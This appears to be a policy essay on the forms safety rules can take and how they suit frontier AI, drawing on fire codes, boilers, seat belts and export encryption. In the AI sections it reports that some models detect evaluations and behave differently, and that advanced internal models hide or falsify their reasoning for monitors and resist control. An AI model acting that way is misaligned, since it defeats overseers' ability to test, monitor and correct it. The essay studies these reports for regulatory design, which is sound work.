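# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules for frontier AI

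## Four ways to write a safety rule

Governments regulate the safety of kitchens, cars, pipelines and nuclear plants, and in recent years they have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A safety rule can take four basic forms. A prescriptive rule requires or forbids a specific action, design or technology. A performance standard sets a result that a company must achieve, usually in a test, and lets the company choose the method. A management-based rule requires a company to identify its own risks, make a plan to address them, carry it out, and check and record the results. A general duty is a broad legal obligation to avoid harm, which authorities enforce mainly after harm or serious danger has appeared.

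### One kitchen, four rules

Fire safety in a restaurant kitchen can illustrate all four types of rule. A prescriptive rule might read: *Keep a Class K extinguisher, the type for burning cooking oil, within 30 feet of every fryer.* This is close to real law. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Hotel kitchen hoods* lists the 30-foot requirement along with many similar ones. For example, hotels must have the extinguishing system serviced at least every six months, and the manual pull station must be 10 to 20 feet from the hood. An inspector can check most of these requirements in an afternoon with a tape measure and the service log.

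A performance standard for the same kitchen could require that the extinguishing system put out a burning fryer under test conditions and that the oil not catch fire again. The American version is UL 300, a fire test that the certification company Underwriters Laboratories introduced in November 1994. According to the Town of Brighton's *Kitchen Fire Suppression/Ventilation* page, the test was introduced because restaurants had moved from animal fat to vegetable oil, which burns hotter, and newer, better-insulated fryers were slow to cool. UL 300 is harsher than the test it replaced. According to the Fire Equipment Manufacturers' Association's *Restaurant Fire Protection Changes UL Standard 300* (2021), it uses a commercial gas fryer instead of a fabricated pan, and the oil burns for two minutes instead of one, with the fuel still on, before anyone tries to put it out.

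The management-based rule reads: *The operator must assess the fire risks on the premises, record the precautions it will take, put them into practice, monitor them, and redo the assessment when the kitchen changes.* It does not mention fryers. A pizzeria with a wood-fired oven and a chip shop with six fryers would write quite different plans, and both could comply. Articles 9 and 11 of the UK Government's *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, impose much the same duties.

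The last way is to impose a general duty: *The operator must take every reasonable precaution to keep people in the building safe from fire.* Article 8 of the same Order imposes a duty of this kind, as does the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. An inspector or a court decides what counts as reasonable, sometimes after the building has burned down.

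The Order contains all four forms. Besides the duty and the risk assessment, article 14 includes a prescriptive rule that emergency doors open in the direction of escape, and a loose performance standard that people be able to get out as quickly and safely as possible. Because one statute can mix forms, it makes little sense to ask whether a whole statute is "prescriptive", and a reader of an AI bill has to classify each requirement separately.

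### Means or ends, one link or the whole risk

In 2018 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, published a report on regulating high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The committee that wrote it found the existing labels for rules so muddled that it replaced them with two questions. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sets these out. The first is whether a rule commands a means (an action to take or avoid) or an end (an outcome to reach or avoid). The second is whether the rule targets one contributor to the harm (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro). The examples below are the committee's.

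| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** (one link in the chain to harm) | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve | Performance standard: show that all occupants can leave a building within a set time |
| **Macro** (the whole risk) | Management-based rule: establish and execute a safety management program | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

The micro/macro question is less obvious than the other one, but it is probably more important for AI. The extinguisher rule and the fryer test both deal with one link, burning oil, and neither addresses a locked exit. A regulator who relies on micro-level rules therefore needs many of them and has to know in advance where the links are. The management-based rule and the general duty also cover the locked exit, as well as dangers the regulator never thought of, provided the operator thinks of them.

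The committee acknowledges that the cells match the familiar names only loosely. American fuel economy rules set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet without setting requirements for weight, engine size or aerodynamics. The committee classes them as macro-level because they target the goal directly, but most people would call a measured fleet average a performance standard. Disclosure rules are also hard to classify. A duty to publish test results is a micro-level means if the purpose is to inform buyers, but closer to a management-based rule if the purpose is to make the company's own managers confront the results.

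### Why the labels mislead

People who work in regulation now tend to use "prescriptive" as a criticism and "performance-based" as praise. American policy has encouraged this. Bennear and Coglianese note in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that presidential orders since the early 1990s have told federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. Anyone proposing a rule therefore has a reason to call it performance-based. Some professionals apply the term to a requirement to run a safety management program, although such a requirement sets no level of performance. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), a summary in The Regulatory Review by members of the National Academies committee, treats this usage as a mislabelling. A management-based rule is prescriptive in the ordinary sense of the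 word, since it orders managers to take certain steps and accepts no substitute for them.

A true performance standard can also be as rigid as a list of required equipment. UL 300 does not require a particular extinguishing agent. But dry chemicals, the older technology, do not cool the oil enough to stop it reigniting, and according to the Town of Brighton every compliant system uses a wet agent, so in practice a restaurant owner has to buy a wet system. In a 1988 case cited by the Mercatus Center, an American court made the same point about cars, saying that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is hardly different from requiring headlights. The White House budget office has called it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe a standard as a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it.

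That seems slightly too strong for the fryer test. Someone who invents a better agent can submit it, and if it passes, nobody has to amend the standard, as they would if the rule said "use a wet agent".

The test method can also make a rule rigid. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, gives the example of nuclear plants. A rule may require only a certain level of safety, but the company loses much of its freedom if it has to demonstrate that level with a highly specified computer model that the regulator must approve. An AI developer would likewise lose much of its freedom under a law that set a safety outcome and then dictated the testing protocol line by line.

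### Form is separate from detail

How specific a rule is is a separate question from its form. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with plants beside a railway line. One performance standard might require that vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while another might require that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both regulate the result and let the railway choose how to achieve it, but an inspector can check only the second without making a judgment call.

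The other kinds of rule can also be vague or specific. Article 13 of the British Order and Minnesota's rule both require equipment, but the British Order requires only "appropriate" fire-fighting equipment, while Minnesota requires one 1.5-gallon Class K extinguisher for the first four fryers holding up to 80 pounds of oil. A management-based rule can require only a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, or it can list the hazards to cover, specify which officer signs and set a date for the next review. Even a general duty can be precise if the statute specifies how many injuries or how much damage triggers liability.

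Writing on AI often conflates how detailed a rule is with what kind of rule it is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules. Its sample principle is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", and one of its sample rules requires developers to fine-tune models with a named training method. Moving from that principle to that rule adds detail, but it also turns a general duty into a prescriptive rule. The paper's account of the trade-off is sound as far as detail is concerned. Specific wording gives companies certainty and is easier to enforce, but it dates quickly and encourages box-ticking, while broad wording adapts better but is harder to enforce. However, a drafter who has only this spectrum may overlook detailed management-based rules, which can set precise requirements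 for a company's processes without prescribing any technology.

Drafters also combine these forms. An equivalency clause requires a specific technology but lets a company use another if it can show comparable performance. The National Academies observe that management-system rules usually operate alongside micro-level rules for particular dangers. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI needs "leashes" (management-based rules) in place of "guardrails" (prescriptive rules and performance standards). Their argument is therefore about which form regulators should mainly rely on, and the others may still have a place. Which form should be the main one depends on the hazard, the companies and the regulator.

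### What frontier AI is

General-purpose AI models handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and operating a computer. Frontier AI models are the ones at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating these systems in 2023, note that people also use the term for any model above some level of danger. The difference matters in a statute because a model that the field has overtaken stays in the category only under the second definition.

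Lawmakers have mostly wanted a numerical threshold, and they have based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. If a compute threshold stays fixed, it will eventually cover models well behind the leading ones.

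As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. The leading systems work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Cost helps keep the number of leading companies small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

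### From training to release

The Report describes development in stages. Workers first collect and filter enormous amounts of data. In pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with worked examples and with rewards for good outputs. Engineers then add filters, tools and an interface to turn the model into a product. A company can release the model as a paid service or as a file that anyone may download. It can also deploy the model internally, for its own staff, which a rule that applies only "before public release" would not cover.

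Much of this involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of virology questions or a mock computer network to break into. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in that results before deployment often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The Report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), includes the more troubling finding that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes a performance standard for AI harder to trust than one for fryers, because burning oil does not change its behaviour when it is being tested.

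A company's safety framework is a written plan saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. In all three, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. The commitments can be quite open-ended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that lists worrying capabilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". A framework that a company adopts voluntarily is not regulation, but a law that requires the company to write one and follow it is a management-based rule.

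### The harms in view

Frontier AI rules aim mainly at three dangers. The first is help with weapons, especially biological and chemical ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice with such weapons. The second is cyberattacks, where the harm has already begun. Criminals use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in 2025 an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Many other AI harms, including discrimination and job losses, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, as Toner and Fist stress, and need other laws.

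The evidence for the three is uneven. The Report considers the empirical evidence on cybersecurity robust. For risks that depend on future capabilities, which account for much of the concern about loss of control, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

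## What to find out before choosing a form

A drafter can narrow the choice of form a good deal by finding out some facts about the hazard, the companies and the regulator. Six questions cover most of it, and they work best in this order:

1. Can anyone measure the harm, or something that reliably tracks it, before it happens?
2. Does anyone know which precautions work?
3. How alike are the companies that would have to take them?
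4. How fast do these facts change?
5. Does each company know more about its risks than the regulator does, and does it gain by using that knowledge for safety?
6. What can the regulator inspect?

Measurement comes first because a regulator who can measure the result can require it and leave the method to the company. Without a usable measurement, a prescriptive rule can require a precaution if the drafter knows of one that works, suits every company and will still work in a few years. Otherwise somebody has to look for precautions company by company, and a lot then depends on what the companies know and stand to gain. Inspection comes last because the earlier answers determine what there is to inspect, which might be a test result, equipment or a plan. A rule of any form will do little if the regulator cannot inspect it.

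Each of these questions can be answered for American meat safety. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe how federal inspectors relied for decades on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover a limited number of samples, and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Production methods were changing quickly. The companies knew their own processes and had some interest in safety, since a firm known for making people ill loses customers. But illnesses are hard to trace to one plant, which weakened that interest. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to find the points in its own process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each and monitor it. The department supplemented this with performance standards for two kinds of bacteria. But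 Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the department's inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' control plans.

### The matrix: measurable outcomes and similar companies

Coglianese and Lazer reduce much of this to two dimensions: how cheaply the government can assess outcomes, and how homogeneous the regulated companies are. In the report's terms, their matrix looks like this:

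| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies varied, or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes cheap to measure** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Outcomes costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

If a government could research, write, monitor and enforce rules at no cost, any form would work equally well, because officials could write an endlessly detailed prescriptive rule and amend it whenever the technology changed. Real governments have to limit these costs, so each cell contains the forms that require the least of the work that is expensive in that cell's circumstances.

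Where outcomes are easy to measure and companies are alike, prescriptive and performance-based rules both work, though Coglianese and Lazer generally expect performance standards to be cheaper because each company can look for the least costly way to comply. Performance standards have a clearer advantage where outcomes are measurable but companies differ, since a single required technology will be wasteful at some sites and too weak at others. If nobody can measure the outcome but the companies all do roughly the same thing, the regulator can pay once to find a good precaution and order everyone to use it. The hardest case is where the regulator can neither measure the outcome nor find one method that suits every company. The remaining option is then a management-based rule, which requires companies to find their own precautions.

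A performance standard can rely on indirect measurement. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector in the chimney. A drafter should therefore look for a good proxy before giving up on performance standards. For AI, the obvious candidate is training compute, which is about as easy to measure as fuel, but there is no fixed formula for calculating danger from it.

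An industry is homogeneous only if most companies operate in similar ways at a given time and their technology is fairly stable over time. An industry of identical companies that all change their methods every year therefore belongs in the right-hand column.

The matrix leaves out general duties, and both of its dimensions are matters of degree. Coglianese and Lazer also concede that good management may sometimes beat the available technology even in a uniform industry. More importantly, management-based rules occupy their cell largely because the alternatives fail there. Their benefits depend on whether companies plan for the public's interests as well as their own, and their record in practice is mixed.

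### What a company gains by looking

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's incentives as two decisions. It first decides whether to study its risks and make a plan, at a cost *C*. It then decides whether to carry out the plan, for a gain or loss *M* that it learns only by planning. Without regulation, it will plan if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

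Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to a company, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100,000, so the company will pay for the study if it costs less. Some companies need no rule, because planning and acting are both profitable. Others would profit from acting but don't expect enough benefit to justify the cost of looking for improvements, and a requirement to plan may be all they need. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals. Its law requires companies to write plans for using less of them, but not to follow those plans.

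Companies have less reason to investigate if they must act on what they find. Suppose the same study also has a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then make the company adopt at a cost of $2 million. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not do it even if it were free. If the company has already done the study, it has a reason to hide the result. A rule that requires companies to act on their findings must therefore also require the investigation and let the regulator see the data behind it.

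The penalties also have to be large enough to make companies carry out their own plans. A company that would lose $2 million by following its plan will do so only if the expected penalty for ignoring it is more than $2 million. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million.

Coglianese and Lazer think companies most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act. Frontier AI developers have some reason to do both, since a disaster would be bad for business. But an evaluation that reveals a dangerous capability can delay a product or require expensive safeguards, which gives developers a motive not to test too thoroughly.

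### Deciding in advance or case by case

Rules also differ in whether their content is worked out before or after people act. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses this choice as a problem in economics. He calls a law a "rule" if its content is set before anyone acts, and a "standard" if an official or a court decides afterwards what it required. A duty to keep an extinguisher within 30 feet of the fryer is a rule in this sense, and a duty to keep "appropriate" equipment is a standard. These terms are easy to confuse with the ones used in this report, because a performance standard with a number in it is one of Kaplow's rules. He separates the question of timing from that of how simple or complicated a law is.

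Rules generally take more work to create, because the drafter has to do the research up front. Standards take more work to use, because every company has to work out what the law means for it, and then an adjudicator has to work it out again. So the choice between them depends largely on how often the issue comes up.

As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule costs $2 million to research and write and $5,000 to apply in each case, while an open-ended standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply in each case, counting costs to both the company and the government. The rule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves $45,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper overall after 40 cases.

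Now let the technology change. If the rule is useless after a year, the government has to write ten versions in a decade at a cost of $20 million, while the open-ended standard can keep its wording. The break-even point moves a long way:

| How long each version of the rule lasts | Drafting cost over ten years | Cases needed before the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | $2 million | 40 |
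| Two years | $10 million | 218 |
| One year | $20 million | 440 |

Five AI developers, each with four new models a year, would produce 200 cases in a decade. On these figures, the detailed rule is much cheaper if it lasts ten years, slightly more expensive if it lasts two, and about twice as expensive if it lasts one. The table makes the pessimistic assumption that a revision costs as much as the original. A regulator could avoid that cost by leaving the rule unchanged, but companies would then be paying for an obsolete precaution.

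These totals leave out the harm itself. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because a court that explains "reasonable precautions" only afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. Fast change favours open wording, while the possibility of an irreversible accident favours settling the important requirements in advance. A management-based rule partly avoids this conflict. The law stays general, but the company has to write down specific precautions before it acts, and the regulator can read them.

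### The argument from variety

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the best-developed case for relying mainly on management-based rules for AI, essentially arguing that AI belongs in the bottom right cell. It compares general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife with an unlimited number of blades. People use the same model to draft contracts, write recipes and summarise medical notes. These varied uses produce varied harms, and the models themselves differ in architecture, training and data. They also change after release, as developers update them and users find new ways of prompting them.

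One argument against prescriptive rules is that a regulator would have to foresee a model's uses and harms in enough detail to order the right precaution for each. Developers are often surprised by what their own models can do, so officials are unlikely to predict it. Coglianese and Crum conclude that prescriptive regulation of these models is generally infeasible.

Performance standards do somewhat better. They can work when a model has one narrow job, and Coglianese and Crum see no reason to exempt an AI-assisted braking system from the test other brakes must pass. But a model's job can change. A restaurant might install a model to take orders and later let it answer questions about allergens, where a mistake can kill someone. A test designed for taking orders would miss that risk. Even for a single quality such as safety, someone has to define a measurable level. In *How to Regulate Artificial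 Intelligence*, an earlier version of the argument that he wrote alone for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?"

Liability doesn't require anyone to predict how harm will happen. But it applies only after the harm, and an uncertain court case is a weak deterrent. It can also be hard to say who is responsible when one company trained the model, another adapted it and a customer misused it. A plaintiff may have to prove that the developer's conduct caused the damage and that the damage was foreseeable, which is difficult when a model has done a task in an unexpected way.

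That leaves management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Crum call "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" so much variety. A developer would need procedures such as adversarial testing, which it would revise as users report problems and auditors would check. Regulators could also issue specific orders alongside such a rule. Coglianese and Crum suggest, for example, requiring a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. They also warn that without continuing oversight, companies may produce the required plans only as a formality.

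### Few developers and a short list of hazards

This account is convincing for AI in general but much less so for frontier AI, where the regulated companies are a handful of developers and the harms in view are mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Leashes, not guardrails* illustrates the variety of harm with a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media feeds that may have contributed to a girl's suicide, and biased classification software. These harms have little in common, but a frontier AI law does not have to deal with them. A regulator who wants to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen does not need rules for the model's unrelated outputs, such as cooking recipes.

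The leading developers also resemble each other far more than food-processing companies do. They all train their models in the same stages, and their safety frameworks have the same basic structure. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do not depend on how the model is used. If there is a well-established way to protect weights, the variety of uses is no reason not to require it.

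Some of the harm does not involve customers. Mills (2026) notes in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Foreseeing every way the public might use those models would not have helped prevent these incidents.

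Coglianese and Crum could reply that a hazard can be easy to name and still hard to measure. A statute can name "helps a novice build a biological weapon" in one line, but a regulator cannot test for it by having a novice try to build one, and evaluations are an imperfect substitute. The two could also reply that the list of hazards may be incomplete, and that only a rule aimed at the whole risk covers a danger nobody has listed.

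The other reply, which seems stronger, is that homogeneity in the matrix also requires stable technology, which frontier AI clearly lacks. For example, developers have had models write out their reasoning before they act, so that a monitor could catch dangerous plans. A few years ago, this would have been a natural precaution to write into law. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. A company could comply fully with a rule that required such monitoring and get less and less protection from it.

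So frontier AI probably does belong in the bottom right cell, but mainly because it changes quickly and its worst harms are hard to measure. If the problem were that the companies varied too much, no common precaution would suit them all, however often the regulator revised it. But rapid change is an objection only to precautions that will soon be out of date, so a drafter can still write prescriptive rules for the more durable ones.

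Having so few companies also gives the regulator an option that the matrix does not show, which is to set different conditions for each company if necessary. Differences between companies make a regulator's job harder partly because it has to learn about each one separately. That is impractical with thousands of meat plants or restaurants, but a well-staffed agency could get to know five AI developers quite well.

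### Whether the companies know enough

Management-based rules assume that companies understand their own risks and the possible remedies better than the government does. Coglianese and Lazer state this openly as an assumption. They claim only that companies can work out how to reach the goal more easily than officials can, which does not guarantee that companies can work it out.

Mills's report is the most direct evidence on this for frontier AI. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and researchers have not found a technical solution. Some insiders think one can be found, while others think companies should stop training new models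 altogether.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common these views are. But in September Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

If the report is broadly right, the companies know a good deal about the hazard and much less about the remedy. They have run the tests and seen the models misbehave, so they know far more about the hazard than any regulator does. That supports requiring them to investigate and report. It gives less support to the next step in a management-based rule, where the company chooses and carries out adequate precautions, because there may not be any. A chemical plant that finds a dangerous reaction can usually add a relief valve, but an AI developer might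 complete an honest risk assessment and find no adequate precaution. A management-based rule for frontier AI therefore needs to specify what happens in that case, for example that the company may not continue training the model or start using it. That part of the rule would be prescriptive, and the regulator could write it without knowing how to fix the model.

Coglianese and Crum say that firms are generally better placed than regulators to understand these risks, "assuming they have the right incentives". Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In reply, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and that it had already delayed pre-training a recent model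 to improve security. Both the employees and the companies could be right, since a company can accept some delays and still take more risk than the public would want. A drafter does not have to decide who is right about the executives, because the disagreement inside the companies already makes it risky to adopt a rule that works only when management has good motives.

Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, which would make inspection harder. A regulator can test a public model as a paying customer, but it can examine an internal one only if the law gives it access.

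## Prescriptive rules and the cases where they came too early

Some prescriptive rules have saved many lives, though such rules usually attract attention when they go wrong. The history of steam boiler regulation is especially useful because Congress passed two laws to address the same hazard, and only the later one worked.

### Boilers

The first federal safety regulation in the United States was an 1838 law on steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reconstructed explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) from 1825 to 1860, and found no significant effect from the law. It required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income from the work was the $5 boat owners paid per inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector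 could only examine a boiler by eye, which reveals little about whether it will burst. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

The 1852 law was much more specific. Inspectors, now working for a federal service, had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It also required iron plate to be stamped according to quality, and it required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

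Langlois and colleagues' figures average about 8.7 explosions per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew from 1845 to 1852, and about 2.4 from 1853 to 1860. The law did not cause the whole fall, because boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. If the earlier trend had continued, the later average would have been about 6.4, so roughly a third of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Some of the rest may be due to better equipment that spread just before 1852, especially a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked.

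Engineers had also learned more about the hazard. In the 1830s many people believed that water could break down into hydrogen inside a boiler and explode. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, using what historians consider the first federal research grant, disproved this in experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. But it printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion continued until the Patent Office circulated long extracts in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations.

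Factory boilers stayed dangerous for longer. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then adopted a short set of rules on matters such as pressure limits and rivets, and in 1914 the society produced a national Boiler Code. Parts of it are now law in 49 of the 50 states.

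*A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California boiler official, reports that 300 to 400 violent boiler explosions a year killed 400 to 500 people in the early 1900s. ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002) gives 14 deaths in 2000 and 12 in 2001, figures that include other pressure vessels. Annual deaths fell by about 97% while the population more than tripled.

This comparison is much cruder than the steamboat one, since it has no trend to measure the Code against. Factories switched from steam engines to electric motors over the same period. Insurers were also inspecting boilers long before the Code existed, and Cook reports that they condemned nearly 30,000 between 1866 and 1920. The Code surely helped, but nobody can say how much of the 97% is due to it. It also could do little about careless operation. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel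 Incidents* (1997), from the boiler inspectors' organisation, lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of modern incidents.

### Seat belts

Seat belts needed two prescriptive rules. American regulators required carmakers to fit them from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore one. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them.

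Britain provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. When it required people in front seats to wear belts in January 1983, use rose from about 40% to over 90%. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The Effects of Seat Belt Legislation on British Road Casualties*, estimated that the law reduced the number of people killed or seriously injured by 23% among drivers and 30% among front-seat passengers, after allowing for existing trends, traffic and petrol prices. They found no comparable fall among people the law did not cover, such as pedestrians and back-seat passengers, which makes it hard to attribute the change to safer roads.

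American estimates vary more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that belts saved lives, but considerably fewer than NHTSA's figures implied. One possible reason is that cautious drivers are the first to wear belts, so comparing belted and unbelted people attributes some of the effect of careful driving to the belts.

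A related American rule lasted about a year. It required that 1974-model cars not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and by the end of 1974 Congress had barred NHTSA from imposing it.

### What the successes had in common

With both boilers and seat belts, people understood how the harm happened. A boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds what its metal can hold, and an unbelted driver keeps moving when the car stops. The technology was also fairly stable. Langlois and colleagues note that the western steamboat engine had reached its essential form by the end of the 1830s, and later improvements did not make a pressure test obsolete. Finally, inspection was easy, since an inspector needs only a pump and a gauge to test a boiler, and a police officer can see a belt through a window.

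The 1838 law shows that a stable technology is not enough for a prescriptive rule to work. The law lacked a useful test, and the people running the boilers did not understand why boilers exploded.

Coglianese and Crum give an AI example of a rule that is easy to check but addresses the wrong cause. A law could forbid developers to use race as a variable in their models, and an inspector could check the list of inputs. But a model can still discriminate through variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes. The ban might also stop developers from using data on race to detect this discrimination.

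### The red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard cautionary tale about premature regulation. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the countryside and 2 in towns, according to Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*. It also required three people for each vehicle, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

Retellings have exaggerated the story of the Act. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) repeats one writer's claim that it stopped British innovation in powered road transport for over a quarter of a century. Kyprianou writes in a blog post for the Open University's law school that stagecoach and railway companies lobbied for the Act because they feared cars would replace them, but there were no cars in 1865. *The growth of motor traffic*, from the British government study *Traffic in Towns*, says the Act targeted steam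 coaches that competed with the railways. It dates the first motor vehicle on British roads to 1888 and concludes that the Act held the invention back "for a few years".

Parliament had also relaxed the law before then. According to Public Record Office Victoria, councils gained the power to drop the flag, though few used it, and the walker could be as little as 20 yards ahead. The constable who stopped Walter Arnold's car in Kent in January 1896 objected that nobody was walking in front but did not mention a flag. Arnold's fines and costs came to over £4, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red flag*.

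Later that year, Parliament created a separate class for light vehicles and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Parliament therefore removed the obstacle 31 years after passing the Act, but about eight years after the car arrived. The harm is hard to estimate. French and German manufacturers got a head start, but Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914. The Act may have done more damage to light steam carriages in the 1860s and 1870s, but that damage would be harder to detect because hardly anyone built them.

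### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Ordinary software for foreign customers could use keys of at most 40 bits to scramble data, and RSA keys of at most 512 bits to set up a secure connection. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and the 128-bit keys allowed in the US have about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Because of the export limits, companies such as Netscape shipped a browser with strong encryption to Americans and a version with weak encryption to everyone else.

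Faster computers and online shopping made the limits untenable. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. The government loosened the rules in stages and in January 2000 dropped the key-length limits for most retail products.

The weak ciphers outlasted the law by 15 years. Many websites still supported the export versions so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack in which someone positioned between a user and a website could trick both into using a 512-bit RSA key. Breaking that key took only hours and about $100 of rented computing. Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to it.

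The export rules were only partly responsible for these flaws. FREAK also relied on a bug that made browsers accept a weak key they had not asked for, and website operators had had 15 years to turn the old ciphers off. The government also intended the export limits to keep foreign encryption weak enough for its intelligence agencies to break, not as a safety precaution. The lesson for safety regulation is that once a rule has shaped software that has to work with other software, repealing the rule does not remove what companies built to comply with it. There is no reliable total for what the two flaws cost.

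### Adaptive headlights

An adaptive driving beam keeps a car's high beams on and dims only the part that would dazzle another driver. Europe permitted the technology in 2006, and it started to appear on cars there in 2012. The United States permitted it in February 2022, in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022).

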